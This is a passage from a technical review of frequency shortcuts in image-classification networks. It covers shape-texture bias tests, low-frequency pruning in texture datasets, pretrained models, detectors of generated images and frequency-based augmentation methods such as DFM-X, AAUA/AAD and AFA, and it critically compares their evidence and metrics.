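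Kim and colleagues instead made new images that showed pure shapes and pure textures separately, drawn from ten categories that people identify mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture. They scored a network by how high it ranked the correct answer among all its classes. A ResNet50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the 2019 images but 0.49 on this test, which means it had almost no preference either way.

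Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures are more relevant than shape bias to whether networks lack knowledge, because shape bias is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. On the new images, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognised an average of 46% of the pure shapes and 63% of the pure textures, so they had evidently learned something about object shapes. But Kim and colleagues chose categories with distinctive shapes or textures that networks could recognise, so the result does not show that networks know the shape of a zebra or a container ship.

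Researchers have begun to treat preference and reliance as separate properties. *The Shape of Events*, a 2026 paper on training networks to use edges, reports both a cue-conflict test and a shuffling test and describes them as complementary. It therefore reports a shift of preference towards shape and does not claim that the network has stopped relying on texture.

Resolving the dispute either way would not settle the case of frequency shortcuts, because frequencies do not divide neatly into texture and shape. A sharp outline contains a wide range of frequencies, and a zebra's stripes are a repeated texture made of edges. Wang and colleagues describe the siamese cat's frequencies as a shape-based shortcut. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* points out that whether texture is a shortcut depends on the task, because calling it one assumes that shape is the main cue,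 which is not true of textiles or terrain.

### What a sound diagnosis needs

Psychologists who study animals face a similar problem. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by the colours of its walls, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually using the smell of the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, they could no longer tell the colours apart. The experimenters could not have learned this from the rats' success in the original maze, because colour and smell always occurred together there.

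For frequency shortcuts, a convincing diagnosis needs four kinds of evidence. The table applies them to the ResNet18's 5% map for zebras from 2023.

| Requirement | Test | Evidence for the zebra map |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keep only the frequencies in the map | The network recognised 40 of 50 zebras |
| Specificity | Filter other images with this map, and compare it with random maps | It labelled 53 of 450 other images "zebra"; no random maps |
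| Necessity | Delete the frequencies in the map and keep the rest | None |
| Failure when the cue is absent or misleading | Show zebras without the cue, and other things with it | The clothing photograph and its blend with a horse |

Testing whether a network needs certain frequencies takes some care, because a network that loses one sufficient set may use another. Researchers could run the search several times, delete all the frequencies it finds, and compare the loss in accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random frequencies at a similar distance from the centre of the spectrum. A much larger loss from deleting the found frequencies would show that the network needs them, although it might need others as well.

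A misleading cue would show what happens when the two disagree. The clothing example could become a systematic test with images whose spectrum is

$$F_{\text{hybrid}}=M\,F_{\text{zebra}}+(1-M)\,F_{\text{other}}$$

where M is the zebra map, with ones for the frequencies it keeps and zeros elsewhere. Each hybrid takes about 5% of its frequencies from a photograph of a zebra and the rest from a photograph of something else, such as an ox. If the network usually answered "zebra", and did so much less often when M was a random map of the same size, those few frequencies would be overriding nearly everything else in the picture. An answer of "ox" would mean that the network gives more weight to the rest of the image, however well it recognises zebras from the map alone.

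A test of what the network does without the cue needs objects that people still recognise. The horses in ImageNet-SCT are unsuitable because "zebra" is arguably the wrong answer for them. Photographs of real zebras with their stripes gradually faded would be better. If people could still name the animal well beyond the point of fading at which the network failed, that would be good evidence that the network had not learned enough about the zebra's other features.

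## Low-frequency shortcuts in texture images

A microscope image of tissue has no single object with a characteristic outline, so a network should learn texture. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained on such images depend heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies. When they removed those frequencies and trained new networks, accuracy went up.

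Their four main datasets are 77,000 images of colorectal tissue in 14 classes, 350,000 pictures of textiles in 27 classes, 30,000 photographs of ground surfaces in 40 classes, and 35,000 images of which half are photographs and half AI-generated. They used CIFAR-10 for comparison. Most of the results come from ResNet-50s trained from random weights.

### Cosine waves and diagonals

Şirin and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that also underlies JPEG compression. For a colour channel with M rows and N columns it is

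$$C(u,v)=a_u b_v\sum_{m,n} f(m,n)\,\cos\frac{\pi u(2m+1)}{2M}\,\cos\frac{\pi v(2n+1)}{2N}$$

where $a_u$ and $b_v$ are scaling constants. Here u and v count half-cycles, so u = 4 means two full cycles from top to bottom. Every coefficient is an ordinary real number and has no mirrored partner. The transform also treats the image as if it were reflected at its edges, which avoids the Fourier transform's false horizontal and vertical lines.

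The coefficients form a grid with the lowest frequency at the top left. Şirin and colleagues removed ("pruned") whole diagonals of this grid, along which u + v is constant. The first diagonal has one coefficient, the second has two, and so on, so for d up to 224, removing the first d diagonals deletes d(d + 1)/2 coefficients from each colour channel. A diagonal mixes waves of different directions, but a 224 by 224 pixel image has only 447 diagonals, compared with 50,176 coefficients, which makes it practical to train a new network for many levels of pruning.

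The first diagonal contains only C(0, 0), which carries the channel's average brightness, like the zero frequency of the Fourier transform. Deleting it subtracts that average from every pixel. For example, the eight-pixel row 8, 4, 4, 4, 8, 4, 4, 4 becomes 3, −1, −1, −1, 3, −1, −1, −1. A brighter version of the row, 10, 6, 6, 6, 10, 6, 6, 6, gives the same result.

### Two measurements and a new definition

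In one measurement, the researchers remove some diagonals from both the training and the test images, train a new network, and record its accuracy. This tests how well a network can learn the task without those frequencies.

For the other, they leave a trained network unchanged and delete one diagonal at a time from the test images. The drop in accuracy is that diagonal's "accuracy contribution". This resembles how single frequencies were removed in 2023, but it covers the whole dataset at once.

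Şirin and colleagues define a low-frequency shortcut as one where the accuracy contributions are skewed towards low frequencies and retraining without those frequencies raises accuracy on ordinary test images. This definition applies to a whole dataset, whereas Wang and colleagues look for shortcuts class by class. It also requires that the shortcut lower accuracy on ordinary test images, while a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense performs well on them.

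Two further datasets, of galaxies and satellite photographs, met only half of the definition of a shortcut. The frequency contributions were skewed, but removing low frequencies lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1%, so Şirin and colleagues do not call these cases shortcuts. The removal still raised accuracy on corrupted images by up to 3 to 7%.

### What happened when the low frequencies went

Removing low frequencies raised the ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy on all four texture datasets, by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 0.6%, only twice the standard deviation between runs of 0.3%. The lowest-frequency component had an accuracy contribution of 28% for ground surfaces and 24% for tissue. Networks trained on images without low frequencies relied more evenly on higher frequencies.

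Şirin and colleagues conclude that higher frequencies have more predictive power, but they report in their appendix that up to 87.5% of the high-frequency components can be removed without any loss of accuracy. The useful detail must therefore lie mostly above the first few diagonals but well below the highest-frequency ones.

They also trained a network on images generated by Midjourney and tested it on images generated by Glide. Pruning raised accuracy by up to 25%. They report this as an in-distribution result, but it is an out-of-distribution test because the training and test images come from different generators.

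Fog had the largest effect. It cut the accuracy of the unpruned networks by as much as 70%, and pruning improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%. Part of that gain had little to do with what the network learned, because the researchers pruned the images after adding the fog. Fog is mostly low-frequency, so pruning removed some of it. Under Gaussian blur, pruning sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, because the retrained networks depend more on the fine detail that blur destroys.

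NICO++ is a better test of generalisation because its pictures have nothing added to them. It contains photographs of 60 kinds of object, such as rabbits and flowers, against six kinds of background, including grass, rock and water. Şirin and colleagues trained on four backgrounds and tested on a fifth. Pruning raised accuracy by 8% on one split and 4% on another, and results were similar on seven more. Since these pictures show everyday objects, harmful reliance on low frequencies is not limited to textures. It may depend more on whether the background changes between training and test, which would also explain why CIFAR-10 gained so little.

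### Shading, or just brightness?

Şirin and colleagues describe the lowest frequencies as background features, such as shading and camera effects. These are few and simple, so a network learns them quickly and neglects the many fine details that would be more useful. This agrees with Pinson and colleagues' growth equation.

The paper's appendix suggests something more specific. It gives accuracies with zero to eight diagonals removed for two networks, each trained with six settings per optimiser. The optimisers, SGD and Adam, are both versions of gradient descent. The table shows the averages.

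| Network and images | Nothing removed | First diagonal removed | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with SGD, ground surfaces | 0.690 | 0.760 | 0.768 (four diagonals) |
| ResNet-50 with Adam, ground surfaces | 0.697 | 0.761 | 0.765 (three diagonals) |
| ViT-Small, tissue | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.827 (seven diagonals) |
| ViT-Small, ground surfaces | 0.575 | 0.607 | 0.621 (seven diagonals) |

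In the first three rows, removing the first diagonal gives about nine tenths of the total gain. (The fourth is less reliable. With one of its six settings, accuracy fell from 0.597 to 0.347 after three diagonals and rose to 0.625 after seven, which looks like unstable training.) Removing the first diagonal only subtracts each channel's average from the image, so most of the benefit on these datasets comes from a simple normalisation of brightness and tint. The ordinary training procedure does not already do this, because it subtracts the average of the whole training set rather than the average of each image.

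Pruning may also help by strengthening the texture that remains. Şirin and colleagues rescale the images by the standard deviation of the training set, which they recompute after each level of pruning. Suppose that differences in average brightness between images account for half of the variance. Removing them lowers the standard deviation to 71% of its old value, so rescaling makes the remaining texture 1.41 times as strong. Perfetto, Wilder and Walther (2020), in *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images*, found a related problem in experiments on people, where decisions about contrast normalisation drastically changed the apparent importance of different frequencies.

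The normalisation and shortcut explanations can overlap. If a network uses brightness as a cue to the class, subtracting the average removes a shortcut. If brightness only varies from picture to picture and makes training harder, there is no shortcut to remove. The accuracy contributions cannot distinguish these cases, because a network may fail on an image without its average brightness simply because the image is darker than anything in the training set. Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, removed selected frequencies from generated images but kept the zero frequency to avoid changing the average.

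A fairer test would give each image the average colour of an image from another class. If the network's predictions shifted towards that class, it was using colour as a cue. If it made few mistakes, or its mistakes were scattered over all the classes, the shortcut explanation would be weaker.

Some results suggest that more than brightness is involved. For textiles, the ResNet-50 did best with 17 diagonals removed. That is 153 coefficients in each channel, including waves with up to eight cycles across the image. The textile pictures show people wearing the clothes, so these frequencies carry the background and the outline of the body, much as Şirin and colleagues suggest. Pruning did not help the two vision transformers on this dataset. When the researchers removed the lowest components, contributions to the transformer's accuracy were still skewed towards the lowest ones left. Colour also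 matters, since pruning only the greyscale or only the colour part of the images worked less well than pruning both.

The effect of resolution is harder to interpret. When Şirin and colleagues shrank the images from 224 to 56 pixels a side, the lowest component's contribution rose from 28% to 47% for ground surfaces and from 24% to 35% for tissue. They attribute the rise to shrinking, which concentrates an image's information in its lower frequencies. But the average brightness stays the same, so the likely reason is that the network has less fine detail to use.

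The size of the gains also depends on the unpruned models' accuracy. According to the appendix, accuracies of 89% for tissue and 77% for ground surfaces are close to those in the papers that introduced the datasets. The unpruned ResNet-50s scored five to eight points below these figures. Pruning closed nearly all of that gap, but better training or pretraining might have done so too.

### Pretrained models

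Şirin and colleagues tested five large pretrained models, which might avoid such shortcuts because their training images are far more varied. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP learned from images with captions. Hibou-L and CONCH are pathology models, and CONCH also learned from text. The researchers left each model unchanged and trained one linear layer on top of it.

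| Model | Weights | Test images | Contributions of the lowest components | Accuracy as low frequencies are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86 million | Ground surfaces | 6%, 5% | Rises by up to 1.5% |
| DINOv3 | 840 million | Ground surfaces | 3%, 2.6% | Steady at first, then falls |
| CLIP | 151 million | Ground surfaces | 14%, 8%, 15%, 11% | Falls sharply |
| Hibou-L | 300 million | Tissue | 6–9% | Steady at first, then falls |
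| CONCH | 307 million | Tissue | Strongly skewed | Falls sharply |

Only DINOv2 meets the definition of a low-frequency shortcut. CLIP and CONCH depend more on low frequencies, but they perform worse when those frequencies are removed. Şirin and colleagues suspect that training with captions strengthens this dependence, because captions that describe a picture broadly encourage models to learn broad features.

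The drops are not strictly comparable with the ResNet-50's results, because a ResNet-50 trained on pruned images can adapt all its weights to them, while a frozen CLIP has to process images unlike those it was trained on. DINOv2's small gain is more informative because it came despite this handicap. DINOv3's better result may be due to its size, as Şirin and colleagues propose, but models from different generations can differ in many other ways.

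On tissue images, a ResNet-50 reached an accuracy of 0.84 without pruning and 0.88 with it, against 0.90 for Hibou-L and 0.82 for CONCH. With 25 million weights, it came close to Hibou-L, a specialised model more than ten times its size. It had the advantage that all its weights were trained on 56,000 images from this dataset, whereas only a final layer was trained in the other two models.

Other pretrained models depend most on intermediate frequencies. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) examined two versions of the vision-language model InternVL3. Both were most sensitive to contrast at these frequencies, and suppressing the band where sensitivity peaked reduced their accuracy on ordinary photographs the most.

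### Stained tissue and infrared tissue

An independent study found the opposite pattern in stained tissue slides. In *Anatomy of a failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) imaged sections of prostate tissue in ordinary colour after the standard pathology stain, and in infrared, with ten channels that measure how strongly the tissue's molecules absorb light. They trained ResNet-50s to detect tumours, with different patients in the training and test sets. Then they suppressed one octave of frequencies at a time and measured how much the networks' predicted probabilities changed.

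For stained tissue, frequencies above 56 cycles per image accounted for 51% of the total response. That band contains about half of all frequencies, so this share does not indicate a skew. For infrared images, frequencies below 3.5 cycles accounted for over 70% of the response, although they make up less than 0.1% of the spectrum.

Oh and colleagues confirmed this by retraining the networks on images reduced to a single average value per channel, which removes all spatial detail. The stained-tissue networks lost more than 20 points of accuracy, while the infrared networks lost less than half a point. The tissue's structure had evidently added almost nothing to the infrared networks' accuracy on the test set.

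Networks trained directly on infrared images classified 76.4% of test images correctly, compared with 83.9% for images of stained tissue. Accuracy rose to 83.2% when the researchers first used another network to convert the infrared images into imitation stained ones, so the infrared images already contained the structure that the directly trained networks failed to learn. This is strong evidence of a harmful preference for low frequencies. Lighting is an unlikely cause, because the average of an infrared channel is a chemical measurement.

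The two studies disagree about stained tissue, where Şirin and colleagues found a skew towards the lowest frequencies. The studies used different organs, tasks and measures of reliance. Oh and colleagues also standardised their images' intensities beforehand, which may have reduced differences between slides. This cannot have erased each image's channel averages, since the infrared networks could work from those alone.

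Results from older medical studies are also mixed. In *Facilitating deep learning through preprocessing of optical coherence tomography images* (2023), a VGG16 learned to diagnose retinal disease faster and more accurately from high-frequency versions of the scans than from the originals, though the gap had begun to close after 15 passes through the data. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022) reports that removing high frequencies, which carry fine detail, from mammograms made networks worse at separating soft-tissue lesions from healthy cases but hardly affected radiologists.

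### Detectors of generated images

The spectra of generated images often have conspicuous peaks at regularly spaced frequencies, which arise when a generator enlarges its internal representation into a full-sized image. Mandelli and colleagues removed these peaks and tested five detectors of generated images that had performed well on the intact images. Only one was strongly affected overall, although many researchers had assumed that detectors rely on the peaks. Its detection rate fell by about half on average, ranging from no loss on images from DALL·E 3 to a near-total loss on images from Flux.1. A simple detector built to measure the peaks lost over 80% of its detections when the researchers removed peaks of the matching spacing. A network therefore may not depend on a frequency pattern even when that pattern separates two classes very well.

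Some detectors rely too much on high frequencies in general. In *Frequency Bias Matters*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained four convolutional networks to tell real faces from those made by ProGAN, an older generator. The networks did well on new ProGAN faces but poorly on faces from StyleGAN and on noisy or compressed images. When the researchers trained and tested them on low frequencies alone, accuracy on ProGAN fell, but two of the four, a ResNet18 and an Xception, generalised much better. *FreqDebias* (2025) also found that a standard deepfake detector relied too much on certain frequency bands.

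This result is the opposite of that in the Midjourney and Glide experiment, where removing low frequencies helped. Whether low or high frequencies mislead a detector seems to depend on the generators and the network, so removing low frequencies does not help in every case.

Detectors built on large pretrained models behave differently again. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) used a generator to make almost identical copies of real photographs, then built hybrids that combined the low frequencies of one version with the high frequencies of the other. This is a stronger test than deleting frequencies, because the hybrids look like normal photographs.

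Detectors based on DINOv3 and MetaCLIP 2, a successor to CLIP, relied mostly on low frequencies. Replacing only the lowest frequencies in a generated copy, at most about 1% of the spectrum, shifted the decision from "fake" towards "real". That range includes the zero frequency, so a slight change in average brightness might contribute to the shift. DINOv3 had shown little preference for low frequencies on ground surfaces, which suggests that reliance on them depends on the task as well as the pretrained model.

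In this case the reliance did no obvious harm. Cozzolino and colleagues trained their detectors on fakes from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested them on fakes from ten generators. With the largest DINOv3 model, a randomly chosen fake received a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen photograph 98.8% of the time on average. Accuracy also held up under compression and resizing, which mainly destroy high frequencies. A detector can depend on a small low-frequency part of the image and still generalise well if the generators it is tested on all leave similar traces there.

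## Training methods that reduce reliance on a few frequencies

Pruning low frequencies from every image raised accuracy on textures, but *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* presents pruning as a diagnostic tool and leaves the design of an optimal remedy to future work. Most attempted remedies use data augmentation, altering some training images so that a small set of frequencies no longer predicts the class. This should push the network to use other features. Augmentation often makes networks more robust, but researchers have rarely tested whether it also leaves them with fewer frequency shortcuts.

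### Filtering images with another class's map

The 2023 method DFM-X uses the dominant frequency maps of one network to train another.

1. Train a ResNet18 and compute a map for each class by cumulative deletion.
2. Train a new network. In each pass through the data, select X% of the training images at random.
3. Draw one class's map at random for each selected image. If it belongs to the image's own class, leave the image alone.
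4. Otherwise, keep only the frequencies in the map and train on the result with the original label.

The altered image is

$$\hat x^{\,i}=\mathcal F^{-1}\big[\mathcal F(x^{i})\odot \mathrm{DFM}_k\big],\qquad i\neq k$$

where $x^i$ is an image of class i, $\mathrm{DFM}_k$ is the map of another class, $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. A truck might keep only the frequencies in the ship map, for example, but its label is still "truck". With ten classes, one selected image in ten draws its own class's map, so X = 50 alters about 45% of the images.

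A row of eight pixels can illustrate the intended effect. Suppose a network has to tell the stripes 8, 4, 4, 4, 8, 4, 4, 4 from a single spot, 12, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4. The stripes lack frequency 1, and the spot has an amplitude of 8 at every frequency except zero, so the network can answer "striped" whenever frequency 2 is stronger than frequency 1. If the map for stripes contains frequencies 0, 2 and 6, DFM-X turns the spot into 7, 5, 3, 5, 7, 5, 3, 5 and keeps the label "spot", but the network's rule would label this row "striped". To classify all three rows correctly, the network also has to use frequency 4, which the original stripes contain and the filtered spot lacks.

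Wang and colleagues tested DFM-X on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to the test images at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy with X = 50 for the ResNet18 and X = 30 for the ResNet34.

| Training | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, corrupted | ResNet34, clean | ResNet34, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2% | 77.5% | 93.0% | 79.8% |
| DFM-X | 92.1% | 81.4% | 93.8% | 82.3% |
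| AugMix | 93.4% | 83.5% | 92.2% | 83.7% |
| AugMix + DFM-X | 92.0% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| AutoAugment | 93.5% | 82.8% | 94.1% | 83.7% |
| AutoAugment + DFM-X | 92.7% | 84.4% | 93.7% | 85.7% |

DFM-X helped less than AugMix or AutoAugment, but combining it with either gave the best results on corrupted images. For the ResNet18 trained with AugMix, the extra gain came entirely from noisy images. Adding DFM-X cut errors on these images from 62% to 51% of the plain network's errors, but increased errors on images with blur, weather effects and digital distortions.

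It also improved resistance to adversarial attacks. Under a PGD attack with ε = 4/255, it raised the ResNet18's accuracy from 38.4% to 45.9%. AugMix alone reached 43.4%, and the two together reached 51.0%. At ε = 8/255, it raised accuracy only from 10.0% to 14.2%.

Wang and colleagues attribute these gains to the networks using a wider range of frequencies, though for corruptions they call this a conjecture. They did not compute new maps for the networks trained with DFM-X, or measure TPR and FPR on filtered images. They also did not try random masks of the same size, so the gains might come from deleting frequencies in general, whether or not they belong to a shortcut.

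Even a new measurement could mislead if it used the old maps. Training applies the ship map to images of every class except ships, so the network could learn that an image with only those frequencies is never a ship. Its TPR on filtered ship images would then fall, although it might still rely on the same frequencies in complete photographs. A fair test would need a new search for the frequencies that the new network relies on.

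### Adversarial changes to amplitudes

The method that He and colleagues proposed in 2024 changes the amplitudes of training images to raise the network's loss, and leaves the phases alone. It does not need maps. The idea comes from the growth equation. If a dataset's dominant frequencies influence training, constantly changing the spectrum should keep the network from relying on a few of them.

One module, adversarial amplitude uncertainty augmentation (AAUA), works on low frequencies. For each image and colour channel, it takes a central square of the spectrum with a random width of up to half the full width. It computes the mean μ and variance σ of the amplitudes inside, and how much each of these varies across the batch, $\Sigma_\mu$ and $\Sigma_\sigma$. It then shifts both statistics and rescales every amplitude A in the square to match:

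$$\mu'=\mu+d^{\mu}\,\Sigma_\mu,\qquad \sigma'=\sigma+d^{\sigma}\,\Sigma_\sigma,\qquad A'=\frac{A-\mu}{\sigma}\,\sigma'+\mu'$$

The factors $d^\mu$ and $d^\sigma$ set the size and direction of the shifts. The program adjusts them five times, each time taking a step in the direction that raises the loss:

$$d\leftarrow d+\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_d L\big)$$

For example, amplitudes of 8 and 4 have a mean of 6 and a variance of 4. If the module changes these to 7 and 6, the amplitudes become 10 and 4. AAUA applies the same formula to every amplitude in the square, so it can change the overall level and contrast of the low frequencies but cannot target only the few that a network relies on.

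Adversarial amplitude dropout (AAD) does single them out. It computes how strongly the loss responds to each amplitude, $g=\nabla_A L$, and rescales the results to scores s between 0 and 1. For each frequency it draws a random number p between 0 and 1, and sets the amplitude to zero if s is at least p:

$$A'(u,v)=\begin{cases}A(u,v) & \text{if } s(u,v)<p(u,v)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A frequency with a score of 0.9 therefore has a 90% chance of disappearing from the image.

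The paper's printed equations do not quite match this description. The rescaling formula subtracts the maximum where it should subtract the minimum, so no score would exceed zero and no frequency would ever be dropped. It also uses the signed gradient, although the text refers to its magnitude. Strengthening a frequency that supports the correct answer lowers the loss, so its gradient is negative. Without the absolute value, that frequency would be among the least likely to be dropped.

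Training also penalizes differences between the network's predictions for the original and altered images. He et al. trained on images from one source and tested on others. The PACS dataset contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and Digits combines several collections of digit images. FACT, SADA and FFM also modify frequencies, and AdvST is another augmentation method.

| Method | Digits | PACS | CIFAR-10-C |
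|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 49.3% | 46.1% | 54.1% |
| AugMix | 72.5% | 62.5% | 75.3% |
| FACT | – | 59.1% | – |
| SADA | 76.6% | 65.7% | 77.3% |
| FFM | 73.5% | 70.4% | 77.8% |
| AdvST | 80.1% | 64.1% | – |
| AAUA + AAD | 81.4% | 67.9% | 78.3% |

The new method ranked first on two benchmarks and second to FFM on PACS. AAD, the module that targets the frequencies a network depends on, contributed less than AAUA, which alters low frequencies as a group. Removing AAD lowered the PACS score by 1.4 points, while removing AAUA lowered it by 4.0.

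### Measuring shortcuts again after training

He and colleagues motivate their work by claiming that earlier augmentation techniques improve generalisation but lead networks to use more frequency shortcuts. They base this on the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, but that study found that AutoAugment reduced the shortcuts, while AugMix and SIN weakened them for some classes and strengthened them for others.

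He and colleagues measured shortcuts after training by averaging the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on filtered images over the ten classes of ImageNet-10. They treated higher values as a sign of more shortcuts. The table adds AutoAugment, which they left out, using the average of the 2023 figures.

| ResNet18 training | Average TPR, filtered | Average FPR, filtered |
|---|---|---|
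| Standard | 0.286 | 0.041 |
| AugMix | 0.242 | 0.046 |
| Style augmentation (SIN) | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| FACT | 0.274 | 0.048 |
| AutoAugment | 0.072 | 0.011 |
| AAUA alone | 0.265 | 0.068 |
| AAD alone | 0.280 | 0.083 |
| AAUA + AAD | 0.212 | 0.030 |

The values for standard training, AugMix and style augmentation match the averages of the 2023 results to three decimal places, so He and colleagues probably took them from there. By their own measure, AutoAugment, a standard technique from 2019, had already done better than AAUA and AAD together, with averages only about a third as high. AugMix and SIN also lowered the average TPR, so only their FPRs support the claim that they increase shortcuts.

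AutoAugment's advantage may be partly due to its lower accuracy on complete images. The table from He and colleagues does not include this accuracy, so it is unclear how much of their improvement has the same cause.

The improvement is also small. With AAUA and AAD, the network recognised about 106 of 500 filtered images, down from 143. The choice of search method has a much larger effect, since HFSS more than doubled the average TPR for a plain ResNet18. An average can also hide a strong new shortcut in one class, as with SIN and siamese cats. AAD trains the network on images with missing frequencies, which could change how it classifies filtered images without changing which frequencies it uses in complete ones.

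He and colleagues acknowledge that the metric's reliability is still an open question. Their result is evidence that the two modules together make a network less able to classify images from small sets of frequencies, but not that the network has stopped using shortcuts. An HFSS search of the trained network, with results for each class and for matched random masks, would be a much stronger test.

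### Adding waves instead of removing them

Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, proposed auxiliary Fourier-basis augmentation (AFA), which adds a striped wave to each colour channel:

$$x_c^{a}=\mathrm{clamp}\big(x_c+\sigma_c\,A_{f,\omega}\big)$$

Here $A_{f,\omega}$ is a wave with a random frequency f and direction ω, $\sigma_c$ is its random strength, and the clamp keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The network trains on both the ordinary and the striped images, and the training loss is the average of the two losses. In a ResNet, the two kinds of image also pass through separate normalisation layers, because the stripes would otherwise distort the averages that these layers keep.

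In principle, AFA's added waves could weaken a shortcut, because any wave can now appear in any class. For example, adding a wave of height 2 to a plain grey row of brightness 5 gives 7, 5, 3, 5, 7, 5, 3, 5, but the label is still "grey". However, AFA adds only three waves to an image, one per channel, while a 5% map contains about 1,250, so a shortcut spread over many frequencies could easily survive.

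The table gives accuracy for a ResNet50. PRIME is another method that combines random image transformations.

| Training | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| AFA | 76.5% | 46.2% | 38.1% |
| AugMix | 74.7% | 43.4% | 33.0% |
| AugMix + AFA | 75.6% | 50.6% | 36.3% |
| PRIME | 72.1% | 49.2% | 38.5% |
| PRIME + AFA | 74.5% | 53.9% | 40.9% |

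The comparison is reasonably fair because Vaish and colleagues generally used the same training set-up for each architecture. The main exception favoured a competing method, because they trained the ResNet50 for 180 passes through the data with AugMix alone and 90 with both AugMix and AFA.

The benefit was smaller for a ResNet18. Its accuracy rose from 32.9% to 35.9% on ImageNet-C but fell from 33.1% to 32.8% on ImageNet-R. When Vaish and colleagues added the waves without the extra loss and normalisation layers, accuracy on ImageNet-C was only 33.3%, so most of the improvement there depended on the loss and layers.

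AFA was tested by adding one wave at a time to the test images and recording the error rate for each frequency. Networks trained with AFA made fewer errors, especially at middle and high frequencies. This is unsurprising, because they had been trained on very similar images. The test did not look for shortcuts, and it does not show which frequencies the networks use when no wave is added.

### Targeting sensitive frequencies in a new domain

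Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, used gradients to choose which amplitudes to replace. They are a different team from the one behind DFM-X, and they address a different task, in which the network has labelled images from some domains and unlabelled images from the domain where it will work. Their method mixes the amplitudes of a labelled image, $A_1$, with those of an image from the new domain, $A_2$:

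$$A_{\text{mix}}(u,v)=\big(1-D(u,v)\big)A_1(u,v)+D(u,v)\,A_2(u,v)$$

The mixing weight D is larger where the loss is more sensitive to the amplitude. The method restores the original phase and then blends in some pixels from both images to reduce artefacts.

This study includes the kind of control that DFM-X lacks. The researchers replaced the gradient-based weights with fixed masks that covered low, high or intermediate frequencies. The table compares the best of these, the low-frequency mask, with the full method on images from new domains. The first and third rows give F1-scores averaged over classes, and the others give accuracy.

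| Task | No augmentation | Fixed low-frequency mask | Gradient-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | 31.2 | 36.0 | 36.8 |
| Tumour detection | 91.4 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| Bird calls | 30.1 | 38.4 | 40.7 |
| Galaxies | 54.3 | 80.5 | 83.4 |

The fixed mask gave between 78% and 94% of the full improvement, so most of the benefit did not depend on choosing frequencies by their gradients.

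The researchers also compared the frequencies to which the networks were most sensitive across groups of images. For galaxies, the top 10% overlapped slightly more between different classes in the same domain (0.555) than between images of the same class in different domains (0.545). Overlap is the number of frequencies shared by two sets divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The difference is small, but a second dataset and larger sets of frequencies gave the same pattern. The frequencies to which a network is most sensitive therefore do not depend mainly on the class, contrary to a simple picture of class-specific shortcuts. The study measured accuracy in new domains but did not use filtered images to test for class-specific shortcuts.

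### Which results are comparable

Three of the papers report accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but their baselines differ too much for a direct ranking.

| Paper | Standard training | AugMix | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFM-X, ResNet18 | 77.5% | 83.5% | 81.4% |
| He and colleagues | 54.1% | 75.3% | 78.3% |
| Vaish and colleagues, ResNet18 | 73.7% | 86.5% | 88.2% |

Comparisons within a row are more informative. In their own papers, AFA and the method from He and colleagues outperformed AugMix, but DFM-X did not. Vaish and colleagues mention the computation needed to produce DFM-X's maps but do not test DFM-X against AFA, although two of them worked on DFM-X, one as first author.

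Results on PACS are even less comparable. FACT scores 59.1% in He and colleagues' table but 87.9% in the *D-GAP* paper, because the networks in the *D-GAP* paper trained on several domains instead of one. *D-GAP*'s score of 89.0% is therefore not evidence that it is better than AAUA and AAD, which scored 67.9% on the harder single-domain task.

Scores on corrupted images have also risen since these papers appeared. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C by combining synthetic images with style transfer. Their method targets corruptions in general, not a particular set of frequencies.

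### Greater robustness with more shortcuts

Robustness is a poor substitute for measuring shortcuts, as He and colleagues' results show. When each module was used alone, without the penalty for inconsistent predictions, AAUA reached 65.5% on PACS and AAD reached 63.3%, compared with 46.1% for standard training. But each also raised the FPR on filtered ImageNet-10 images, which He and colleagues interpret as more shortcut learning. If they are right, generalisation improved greatly while shortcuts increased, although their interpretation is debatable because the TPR fell slightly in both cases.

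Adversarial robustness is also an unreliable guide to whether a training method reduces shortcuts. AutoAugment had by far the lowest TPR and FPR on filtered ImageNet-10 images, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced the ResNet18's accuracy under the PGD attack at 4/255 from 38.4% to 32.2%. The 2025 study of ImageNet-1k found that classes with shortcuts were more robust to corruptions and FGSM attacks than other classes. A method could therefore improve robustness to these attacks without removing any shortcuts.

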